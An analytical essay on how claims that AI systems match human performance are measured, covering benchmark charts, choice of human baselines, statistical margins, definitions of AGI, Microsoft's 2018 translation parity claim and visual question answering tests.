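# Measuring whether AI systems have reached human parity, and why limits on deployment complicate the test

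## What a claim of human parity says

An AI system has human parity on a set of tasks when it does them about as well as people do. Researchers, companies and journalists now make such claims about recognising images, reading English, solving competition mathematics and doing a fair amount of office work. Some of them also argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at most tasks, is close or already here. Most of these claims are based on test scores. A rival standard is whether AI can do the work that employers pay people for. This standard is harder to apply, partly because law, ethics and developers' own safety decisions keep some systems out of use regardless of their abilities.

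*Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), charts AI scores on eleven tests between 2012 and 2025. For each test and year, it plots the best AI score as a percentage of a human score, so a line above 100% means that at least one AI system beat the human score.

According to the commentary, the best systems now meet or exceed the human line on ImageNet (naming the object in a photograph), SuperGLUE (a bundle of English-language exercises) and MMLU (questions from many academic subjects). Stanford HAI says systems have "reached or approached" the line on three harder tests, a phrase that covers quite different results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score in 2025 was 93%, against 81.2% for human experts. On MMMU, which has college-level questions with diagrams and tables,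 the best system stood at 88.2% in February 2026, just below the best human expert's 88.6%. The third test is AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Systems are still below the line on SWE-bench Verified, where they have to repair real software faults, and OSWorld, where they operate a desktop computer. The chart also plots VQA (questions about pictures), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and MATH (competition problems), but the commentary does not discuss them.

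Stanford HAI's commentary reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, but a leaderboard later in the same chapter lists the top system at 76.8% in February 2026. The higher number is probably a percentage of the human score, and the lower one the share of faults repaired. Stanford HAI does not explain the difference, and quoting "close to 100%" as a success rate will mislead people.

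Stanford HAI is fairly frank about what the chart leaves out. All eleven tests have answers that a fixed procedure can score, and the chapter warns that such tasks may not capture the breadth of ability that real use requires. Most widely used tests also have the system working alone, although in practice people often steer it and check what it produces. The scores are soft in places, too. Some come from the companies that built the systems, and the AI Index takes these as accurate, even though outside testers have sometimes got worse results from the same models. A model may have met the test questions during training, a problem known as contamination. And some questions are simply broken: the chapter cites a review that found invalid-question rates from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, another mathematics test. (The axis of that graph reads "Precision@50", which ordinarily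 means the hit rate among the fifty questions that a detector found most suspicious. If it means that here, 42% is not the share of bad questions in the whole test.)

### Five blanks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A human baseline is the score of a described group of people on the same tasks. In the strict sense, a system has reached human parity if, on specified tasks and under specified conditions, it performs at most a specified margin worse than a specified group of people. Capability is what a system can do when its operators allow it to try, and deployment is its use for real tasks outside a test. If a system drafts sound contracts in a laboratory but no law firm is allowed to use it, it has the capability but is not deployed.

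A claim of human parity needs to state the tasks, the people the system is compared with, the conditions, the measure and the margin. Public claims tend to leave out at least one of these, and such a claim may be true or false depending on what the reader assumes.

The Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua ran a Russian-language article about the AI Index, *Отчет Стэнфорда* (2026), under a headline that translates as "Stanford report: AI is almost like a human, but doesn't understand analogue time". To support "almost", the article cites computer-use tasks, of which the best models complete 66%, a few points below the human level.

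The tasks come from *OSWorld* (2024), which introduced 369 of them, each with a script that checks the result. Eight depend on Google Drive and some testers drop them, so other accounts give the number as 361. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes most of the tasks in its review, also titled *OSWorld*, as realistic but relatively simple, with fewer than ten steps and a few minutes' work for a person. One instruction reads "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Many of the tasks do not require a graphical interface, and success often depends on how the system interprets an ambiguous request. Other tasks can give the opposite result. On ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces, the best system in March 2026 was right 50.6% of the time and people about 90%. The second half of the headline comes from this comparison.

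Stanford HAI identifies the people tested on OSWorld as computer science students, who solved about 72% of the tasks in a median time of roughly two minutes. They are presumably better with a computer than most adults and less practised with spreadsheets than an accountant. The human line in the chart represents different people on each test: students on OSWorld, expert validators on GPQA Diamond, and the single best expert on MMMU. "Human level" is therefore much harder to reach on MMMU than on OSWorld.

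Test conditions alone can decide whether a model reaches human parity. OpenAI's March 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.4*, revised the score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 64.7% to 74.0%. The improvement came from a setting that let the model see screenshots at their original resolution. OpenAI puts human performance at 72.4%, so the setting moved the model from below human performance to above it. Anyone who reports a score should therefore also describe the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test.

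OpenAI's scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired edition in which XLANG Lab, the group behind the test, dealt with more than 300 issues. But the human score appears to be the 72.36% reported in *OSWorld*, XLANG Lab's page for the original test. If so, the students and the models took slightly different tests, and the students might have done better on the repaired one. Human scores also depend on the test conditions. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, the best model beat human experts by 57.7% to 53.7%, but the experts had fifteen minutes per question and might well have scored higher with more time.

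The headline measure is the share of tasks completed, which doesn't account for time or cost. The test's successor shows more clearly how much this choice of measure matters. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and which the graders score at many checkpoints. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 finishes 44.3% of the tasks completely and earns 77.7% with partial credit. Both numbers are correct, and a journalist could write "fails more than half the time" or "does over three quarters of the work" about the same result.

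Testers who want to claim a match need to fix a non-inferiority margin before the test, which is the largest shortfall against people that still counts as a match. The headline has only the word "almost" in place of a margin. The shortfall was about six percentage points. Sampling error aside, that would count as a match with a margin of ten points but not with a margin of five.

Stated in full, the claim is roughly that in early 2026 the best AI system completed 66% of a set of short desktop tasks, as judged by checking scripts, while computer science students had completed 72% of the original set, and nobody had agreed beforehand how large a gap would count as a match. People can check a claim this specific and tell when it is out of date, as it now is. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a vendor's copy of the official table, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August, in a single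 run of at most 100 steps per task. The best systems are now well past the students' score, so the chart's OSWorld line no longer reflects current results. They are nearing saturation, the point at which scores are so high that a benchmark can no longer be used to tell systems apart. Even saturation would fall well short of showing that a system performs "like a human", since, as Epoch AI point out, it would mean that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks in a Linux environment.

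### From one test to the whole economy

A claim that AI has reached the level of an entry-level financial analyst could be about a test, a task, the job or, on a looser reading, the economy. Each of these claims is harder to establish than the one before.

The relevant test is Finance Agent, which Stanford researchers developed with a large bank and industry experts. It has 537 questions on topics such as information retrieval, market research and financial projections. In Stanford HAI's figures from early 2026, the best system answered 63.3% of them correctly. The chapter gives no human baseline, so the score cannot show whether the system has reached parity even on this test. Real analysts might get 50% or 95%.

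Parity on a task is a stronger claim. It means that the system does a given kind of work as well as analysts do wherever that work comes up, not just on the questions in a test. The gap between the two can be wide. OpenAI report that GPT-5.4 averaged 87.3% on an internal set of spreadsheet models of the sort a junior investment banking analyst might build. The same model scored 56.0% on Finance Agent. Each test can, with some justification, be described as "what a junior analyst does", but the two scores give very different impressions of the model.

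The job consists of such tasks and the work that connects them, including working out what the manager wants, finding the file that nobody mentioned, and noticing in the afternoon that the morning's revenue figure was wrong. A system could match analysts on each task separately and still be a bad analyst. Some evidence on this point, though not about finance in particular, comes from AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of 91 tasks set inside office projects that run over several weeks, with information scattered over thousands of emails, chat threads and transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the top model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. That is a severe measure, and a good professional would surely miss some criteria too. The pattern of errors is more informative, because stronger models satisfied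 the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by piecing together several sources. Piecing sources together is a large part of what distinguishes doing a job from doing exercises.

A claim of economic parity covers most paid work, of which financial analysis is a small part. It means that AI can do this work as well as the people now paid for it, at a cost an employer would accept. On AA-Briefcase, the cost per task ranged from about $0.04 with the cheapest model to over $31 with Claude Fable 5. Whether $31 is expensive depends on whose time it replaces and how long someone spends checking the result, and accuracy scores measure neither.

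### The definitions of AGI behind the claims

People who argue about parity are often arguing about AGI, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI before proposing its own scheme. One of the nine comes from Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, who with Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists. It defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The paper criticizes this definition for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?", which are two of the five blanks.

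OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires more than parity, since the systems must outperform people with little supervision. It also selects tasks by their economic value. Morris and colleagues like that this supplies a yardstick, but they object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may belong to general intelligence without having a well-defined price. They also worry that a system produces economic value only once someone deploys it, so they would rather define AGI by what a system could do. OpenAI seems to rely on the term less than it did. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the company's new statement of principles is less about a future AGI and more about present questions of power.

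Morris and colleagues propose levels of performance instead of a single threshold. Above the lowest level of AI, they compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
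| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold |

A general system earns a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models Emerging overall, although the models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding. Those models are no longer at the frontier, so the rating is out of date, but the scheme still shows how much definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues match Legg's definition to Competent AGI and OpenAI's to Exceptional AGI. A system that outperformed half of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks could therefore meet Legg's definition and still be two levels below the one in OpenAI's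 charter.

The paper proposes no benchmark for its levels and does not specify what share of tasks a system must pass. The levels are also hard to read off the AI Index chart, because a percentile requires the spread of individual human scores and the chart has only one human number per test. That number may be an average, the best expert's score, or something else, so a system that beats it is not necessarily at the 50th percentile.

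The definition people choose also determines what evidence they will accept. Cognitive tasks are easy to put in an exam, so someone who thinks of AGI as Legg does will naturally count the exams that AI has passed. The headline of Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) suggests that success on one test "might point to the first signs of AGI". The test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The best model had scored 48.4% as of February 2026, while human experts scored around 90% in their own fields. The experts in the article deny that the result shows AGI has arrived, but a definition like Legg's makes the headline tempting.

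Someone who accepts the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter can dismiss Humanity's Last Exam because it doesn't test paid work. They would look instead to evidence such as GDPval, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other work products from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to American GDP. OpenAI report that GPT-5.4 matched or beat industry professionals in 83.0% of comparisons. But GDPval is a test with well-specified assignments, so it provides little evidence about the "highly autonomous" part of the definition. The obvious next place to look is hiring, wages and revenue. Two people could agree on every exam score and employment figure and still disagree about whether AGI is here, if one thinks passing the exams is enough and the other expects employment to fall first.

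## Choosing the human group and the standard for a match

GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, has more than one human score. The AI Index chart puts the human baseline at 81.2%, while *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the average for experts in the field at about 70%. A model that scored 75% would therefore beat human experts only by the second figure. The best models now exceed both figures, so the discrepancy no longer matters on this test, but many parity claims rely on gaps smaller than eleven points.

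Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the human baselines in AI evaluations and found pervasive faults. According to Romero and colleagues' summary, samples were small or consisted of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answered different sets of questions, and researchers didn't report how uncertain the human score was. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, cites the review for another fault: developers claim that a model is "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. A tester can avoid most of these faults by settling a few things before the test, starting with whom to recruit.

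### The people and their number

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are usually the cheapest people to recruit. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 424 of them through the site Prolific. They accepted only fluent English speakers with good approval records, from a pool of people who had experience testing AI models. This group is unusual, so a model that outperforms it hasn't necessarily outperformed the average person. The workers took an average of 53 minutes to answer 18 questions, or about three minutes per question. A specialist with several hours would presumably do better on the hard ones.

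The natural comparison group for a claim about people in general is a representative sample of adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. This works for abilities that nearly everyone has, such as following a story or remembering a list, but it makes the test far too easy for specialist work. Most adults can't read Chinese, for example, so a phrasebook app would translate it better than the median adult.

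Claims that AI matches humans at a kind of work therefore require a comparison with people who do that work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills that matter for biosecurity, compares models with biologists who have a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning, and two years of programming in Python. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks for predictions of how scientific experiments will turn out, also matched each participant's field to the questions. Otherwise, chemists' guesses about cell biology, for example, would have lowered the expert average. About 74% of the study's participants had doctorates and 8% had only a bachelor's degree, so the experts' training still varied considerably.

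The hardest standard is the best person alive, which nobody can really test. Testers can report only the best score among the people they tested, and that score rises with the number of people. The better of two experts picked at random falls, on average, at the 67th percentile of the group they came from, and the best of ten at the 91st. (In general, the best of *n* falls at *n*/(*n* + 1).) A laboratory could therefore raise or lower its "best expert" threshold considerably by changing how many experts it tests. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the maximum because the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to estimate.

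An average is easier to estimate. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 30 people has a 95% interval of roughly 5 points either way, and halving that takes 120 people. Published baselines often have fewer people. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, collected 733 attempts at problems from people in the researchers' professional networks, who solved 67.5% of them. There were 31 participation records, but they shared no stable identifier with the attempt records, so the researchers could not say how many different people took part. They mainly wanted to know how long each problem takes, and the data may be good enough for that. It would be a weak parity baseline, because 733 attempts by perhaps two dozen acquaintances contain much less information about people than one attempt each by 733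 strangers.

Recruiting more people also doesn't correct a biased recruitment method. In *PICon* (2026), a test of whether AI personas keep their stories straight under questioning, participants recruited other participants. The researchers stopped after five waves, at 63 people, because the statistics had become stable. But they checked this by comparing each cumulative sample with the previous one, and 53 of the final 63 people were in both, so a significant difference was unlikely. Statistics from a biased sample can also become stable, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs leaned towards Korean nationals.

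### The questions and the conditions

People and models should answer the same questions, and researchers should check that the official answers are right. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine established tests of social, moral and common-sense reasoning and gave them to 117 people on Prolific. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On one test, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The official answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but participants rated the remark 69 on average, on a scale where 100 is definitely supportive.

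A human baseline of 70% on such a test may reflect a poor answer key rather than poor social reasoning. If so, a model that scores 90% has mostly learned to agree with whoever wrote the key. Ying and colleagues deliberately picked subjective tests, so the problem should be smaller in mathematics. They also had people answer with sliders where the original tests use multiple choice, which may account for some of the disagreement. They are mainly interested in *human-like* AI, which makes the same mistakes as people and is uncertain in the same places. Human parity, as used here, only requires a *human-level* system, which scores as well as people do.

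Instructions matter because models and people start with different preparation. *SciPredict* tested models with and without a packet of background knowledge, so it gave its human experts a second round with the same packet. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems design machine-learning experiments, participants described each experiment in words, and an automatic monitor sent back descriptions that were too vague. The human experts had 5.6 proposals rejected per run, against 0.5 for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten, which suggests that they were learning the format as they went. The rejections used none of their computing budget, so the harm was probably slight, but unfamiliarity with the format could have decided the result of a shorter test with no practice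 round.

Burnell and colleagues propose giving people the same tools as the AI, but the tester must still decide which tools both should have. If the test is about remembering historical events, access to a search engine turns it into a test of searching. AI assistance is a difficult case, and studies have treated it differently. The Prolific workers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* could use the internet and AI tools, so long as they didn't rely on AI alone. *ABC-Bench* forbade AI help, and its researchers enforced the ban using screenshots of participants' work and by comparing submissions with answers from AI models. A baseline that allows AI help will rise whenever the AI tools improve, and a model that falls short of it may have lost to a person using another copy of the same model. Such a baseline is more useful to an employer whose staff already use AI, but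 banning AI help is better for a claim about what people can do.

Time limits usually favour the model, because models read and write faster than people. The limit of fifteen minutes per question on LongBench v2 probably put people at a disadvantage. *ABC-Bench* allowed up to five hours per task, which is long for a benchmark but short for laboratory work. Pay probably affects the result by changing how hard people try and who signs up. Prolific workers in two of these studies got £15 or $15 an hour. The biologists got $200 for each task they finished, which works out to $40 an hour if they used all five hours and more if they finished sooner. A flat fee rewards finishing, so a tester who wants people's best work might do better to add a bonus for correct answers.

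Readers can only allow for these choices if they know about them. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report who the human participants were, how the researchers recruited them and got them to perform well, what the participants scored, and how their test differed from the model's. They ask developers with no human baseline to explain why and offer some other comparison. A bad baseline would still meet this reporting standard if the developer described it fully.

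### Three recent designs

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. A system and a large sample of adults would take the same private tests for each faculty. The system's result for each would be the percentage of people it outperforms, giving ten percentiles instead of one score.

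The design would supply the tests that Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI lack. It also compares AI systems with educated adults in general, whereas Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, so its "50th percentile" is a lower bar for tasks that require training.

The median standard is also stricter than it looks. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses, but most people are below the median on at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but it must be well short of half. A system that cleared the median on every faculty would have a more even profile than most of the people it was compared with. That may be a sensible requirement for something called general intelligence,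 but it isn't the same as performing like a typical adult.

The protocol is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. The paper also reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Measuring the top of the scale will require many human participants, because in a sample of 200 the 99th percentile depends on the scores of just two people.

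Romero and colleagues try to avoid new human testing. They collect questions with existing human success rates from international school assessments such as PISA and TIMSS, a public reasoning test called ICAR, a British health study and an AI reliability test. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Language models then use a description of the people who took the test to estimate what share of the world's population would answer the question correctly. The difficulty level of a question is −log*B*(*p*), where *p* is that share and *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A result such as "level 3 in reasoning" would mean the same thing whichever test it came from.

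The estimates by language models are the weak point. To check them, Romero and colleagues gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR the answers were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, which covers schoolchildren in many countries, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at between about 0.5 and 0.7. The unadjusted subgroup rates correlated at about 0.83, so on this more international test the language models seem to have made the ranking of questions worse. Estimating rates for all of humanity from one country's pupils takes more extrapolation than any of these checks, and there is no true figure to compare the result with.

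The attempt did show that a step up in level means very different things for different abilities. The estimated base was about 32 for volume, roughly the amount of material in a task, and about 5 for knowledge. Level 3 would therefore correspond to one person in 33,000 for volume and one in 130 for knowledge. For comprehension the base was close to 1, which means that questions rated as harder were hardly harder for people. Comparing a model's levels across abilities without correcting for these differences will give a misleading profile.

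Jaffe and Sherburn go to the opposite extreme, comparing models with very capable people on a narrow skill. They recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two people attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline. People and models had the same limits of 40 hours on one specialised chip and 120 hours in all, and used the same AI programmer to carry out their experiments. The people could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

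The main measure is how much computing time a participant needs to reach a given score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt at each task, out of three on average, with an average of six model runs, so the comparison favours the people. The model still did better, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much ($282 against $9,123).

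I would put less weight on the exact figure. The interval allows for luck in the choice of tasks and in the model's runs, but it treats the human baseline as exact, and a different two or three experts could easily have set a different best score. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier is also indirect, because the researchers measured the newest models against an older one and converted the result into human units. The size of the lead also depends on the measure. The multiplier puts Claude Opus 5.5 at more than twice as good, but when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the quality of the final results, the same runs put it 14% ahead of the best expert, counting from a deliberately weak starting solution.

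The three designs measure different things, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. Reasoning better than 60% of educated adults would be far from enough to match the researchers in *TasteVal*, and a system that matched them might still be much weaker in memory or social sense.

### Ratios and margins

The percentages in the AI Index chart (model score divided by human score) show correctly whether a model scores above or below people, but the size of the gap means little. Suppose people score 95% on one test and a model scores 97.5%. On another test, people score 50% and the model scores 51.3%. In both cases the model gets about 102.6% of the human score. On the first test, it makes half as many errors as people do, 2.5 per hundred questions instead of 5. On the second, it makes 48.7 instead of 50, a difference hardly anyone would notice in use.

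The ratio also has a different ceiling on each test. A perfect score would plot at 105% on the first test and 200% on the second, so a system whose line flattens out just above 100% may be nearly perfect. At the bottom of the scale, blind guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test scores 25%, which the chart would show as half of human performance if people score 50%. Jaffe and Sherburn deal with this in their measure of final quality by setting the weak starting solution at 0 and the best expert at 1. The easiest remedy is to print both raw scores next to the ratio.

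The tester needs a non-inferiority margin, in addition to a ratio or a pair of scores, to decide whether a small shortfall counts as a match. The margin is the largest shortfall the tester will accept. Using a method from clinical trials, the tester calculates a 95% interval for the model's score minus the human score, and declares a match only if the whole interval is above the negative of the margin.

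Take people who score 90%, a model that scores 88% and a margin of 5 points, and suppose that all answers are independent. With *n* answers on each side, the interval is

−2 points ± 1.96 × √[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / *n*].

| Answers per side | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Result with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −8.1 to +4.1 | Unsettled: the model could be clearly worse or somewhat better |
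| 1,000 | −4.7 to +0.7 | A match, and possibly no real difference |
| 2,000 | −3.9 to −0.1 | A match, although the model is worse |

In the last row, with 2,000 answers per side, the tester can be fairly confident that the model is worse than people, but by less than 5 points. A good report would include both findings, that the model is worse and that it is close enough.

Many benchmarks have only a few hundred questions, so the first row is the usual situation. If the model's true shortfall is 2 points, a tester needs about 1,700 independent answers per side for an 80% chance of showing a match within 5 points. But answers are seldom independent. If the 2,000 human answers come from 100 people who answered 20 questions each, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the human side is worth only about 690 independent answers and the interval widens to roughly −4.7 to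 +0.7. The result still counts as a match within 5 points, but it no longer shows that the model is worse, because the interval includes zero. Giving people and the model the same questions narrows the interval, because some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out.

Choosing the margin means judging how serious errors are, and it can't be derived from statistics. If people make 10 errors per hundred, a system could make up to 15, or 50% more, and still pass with a five-point margin. That might be fine for sorting holiday photographs, but I doubt anyone would accept it for prescriptions.

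A common shortcut is to declare parity when a test finds no statistically significant difference between the model and people. Microsoft used this definition for one of the best-known parity claims in AI. It makes parity easier to claim when a developer collects less evidence. With 200 answers per side, a model that scored 84% would not differ significantly from people at 90%, so it would count as matching them. With 2,000 answers per side, even a model that scored 88% would fail.

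### Microsoft's translation claim

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals do. Other companies made similar claims around that time. Google had written in 2016 of "bridging the gap" between human and machine translation, and SDL said it had "cracked" Russian. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) were more careful than most. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations on a test set, and said that this did not mean error-free translation and might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

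Hassan and colleagues used bilingual crowd workers as raters. Each rater saw a Chinese sentence with one English version and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The system's scores did not differ significantly from those of professional translations, but they were significantly higher than those of translations by non-professionals from the crowd. Whether the system appeared to equal or surpass humans therefore depended on which translators it was compared with. Hassan and colleagues also reported that many crowd translators appeared to know one of the languages only slightly, and that crowd workers often used online machine translation themselves.

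Within months, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined the claim under conditions that its authors considered fairer. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) then combined and extended the early criticisms, using Microsoft's own translations. In one experiment, two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked translations of 299 sentences. The professionals placed the human translations well ahead of Microsoft's (2.25 against 1.20 on a scale computed from the rankings). The non-professionals placed them much closer together (1.32 against 0.94), and the difference was not significant. The professional scores came from only two people, who agreed with each other only weakly.

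In the second, more persuasive experiment, professional translators compared human and machine translations of single sentences and whole news articles, without knowing which was which. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, with the rest ties. This difference was not significant, so using professional raters was not enough on its own to overturn Microsoft's result. When judging whole articles, they preferred the machine 37.0% of the time and the human 52.0%, a significant difference.

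For example, a Chinese article names the same festival in two consecutive sentences. The human translator calls it the "Ullam Cultural Festival" both times. Microsoft's system translates it as the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the second. A rater who sees only the second sentence, and has a hundred others to get through, may well miss the error.

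Läubli and colleagues found two further weaknesses in Microsoft's test. First, Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning. When other raters judged how well the English read, they preferred the human translations even in single sentences. Second, half of the Chinese test articles were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it is probably easier for a machine to translate back into English.

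Microsoft's claim was true by its own definition, for single sentences and those raters. The broader claim that the system translated news as well as professionals did not hold. The team had followed what was then best practice, using methods developed by a yearly translation contest. The contest's organisers were more cautious that same year. When a Czech system significantly outscored the human translation, they warned readers not to take this as parity.

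We can't tell from this evidence whether machines translate as well as professionals in 2026. Most systems of that period translated each sentence separately, so they could translate a festival's name differently from one sentence to the next, whereas current language models can process the whole article. A new claim of parity requires a new test with professional raters, whole documents and texts originally written in the source language.

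Researchers may not report such a test properly. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examines 284 computational-linguistics papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people judged longer machine-written texts. It checks them against 20 basic items that a reader would need to repeat the study, and finds that important ones often go unreported. It also finds a rapid shift towards using human ratings to check AI judges, which then do the rest of the scoring. If these raters are as lenient as the non-professionals were with Microsoft's translations, an AI judge whose scores match theirs will be lenient too, across far more texts than any panel of people could read.

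## Testing visual reasoning against people

In visual question answering (VQA), crowd workers supply the questions, the official answers and the human score. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) used about 205,000 photographs of everyday scenes and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, to write three questions about each. The workers had to stump an imaginary "smart robot" with questions that any person looking at the picture could easily answer, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" Ten other workers then answered each question, usually in one word.

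An answer's score depends on how many of the ten workers gave it, not on a separate judgment of whether it is correct. It earns full marks if at least three workers gave it, two-thirds if two did and one-third if one did. When the researchers scored people against one another this way, people got 83.30% overall, about 96% on yes/no questions and 73% on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number.

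These human scores measure agreement, and people can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose six of ten workers call a wall "white", three call it "tan" and one calls it "off-white". When each answer is scored against the other nine, each "white" worker gets full marks, each "tan" worker gets two-thirds and the "off-white" worker gets nothing, so people average 80%. A model that answers "white" gets 100%. A system can therefore score higher than people on VQA by learning which word most people choose, even if its visual ability is no better than theirs.

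Agrawal and colleagues also tested people who could not see the picture, and these people scored 40.81%. A program that used only the question scored 50.39%, because it had learned from its training data which answers tend to go with a question's opening words. The best program that also used the picture scored 57.75%, so the picture added only about seven points. The researchers nevertheless estimated that this program performed "as well as a 4.74 year old child". They based the estimate on workers' judgments of how old someone would have to be to answer each question, and did not test any children.

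Part of the problem was that the workers looked at the pictures while writing the questions, and people seldom ask whether a photograph shows a clock tower when it doesn't. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that anyone who always answered "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" would be right 87% of the time. For a second version of the test, they showed workers each question with 24 pictures similar to the original. The workers picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer for both, so it must get at least one wrong.

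The fix was partial. Workers found no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the answer was the same for the new picture. But the pictures did matter more on the new test. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition led a question-only program by 12 points on the old test (60.36% against 48.21%) and, with both retrained, by 16 on the new one (59.14% against 43.01%). A score of 43% without the pictures is still high, so a tester should publish a picture-free score alongside the model's and the people's. The 83.30% for people comes from the first version, so using it as the human baseline for the second means comparing scores on different questions.

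### College questions and clock faces

The human baseline on MMMU, the test of college-level questions with diagrams and tables, comes from 90 college seniors, three in each of 30 subjects, who could use their textbooks but not the internet. MMMU reports a lowest human score of 76.2%, a middle score of 82.6% and a best score of 88.6%. Each student answered questions only in their own subject, so the "best expert" in the AI Index chart is presumably a composite of many students. The best of three people chosen at random from a larger group falls, on average, at that group's 75th percentile.

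The best system's 88.2% is well above the middle student's score and 0.4 points below the best student's. That gap is about four of the 900 questions the students answered, too few to show a real difference in ability. The system appears to have matched good final-year students who had their textbooks open. Experienced doctors or engineers might do better in their own fields, but they didn't take the test.

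Much of MMMU tests knowledge that a model can get from reading. ClockBench, the clock-reading test, depends much more on seeing exactly where the hands point. GPT-5.4 High achieved the AI Index's best score, 50.6%, according to *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026). On an older leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, people scored 90.7% and the best model scored 39.4%, so models had narrowed the gap but were still far behind.

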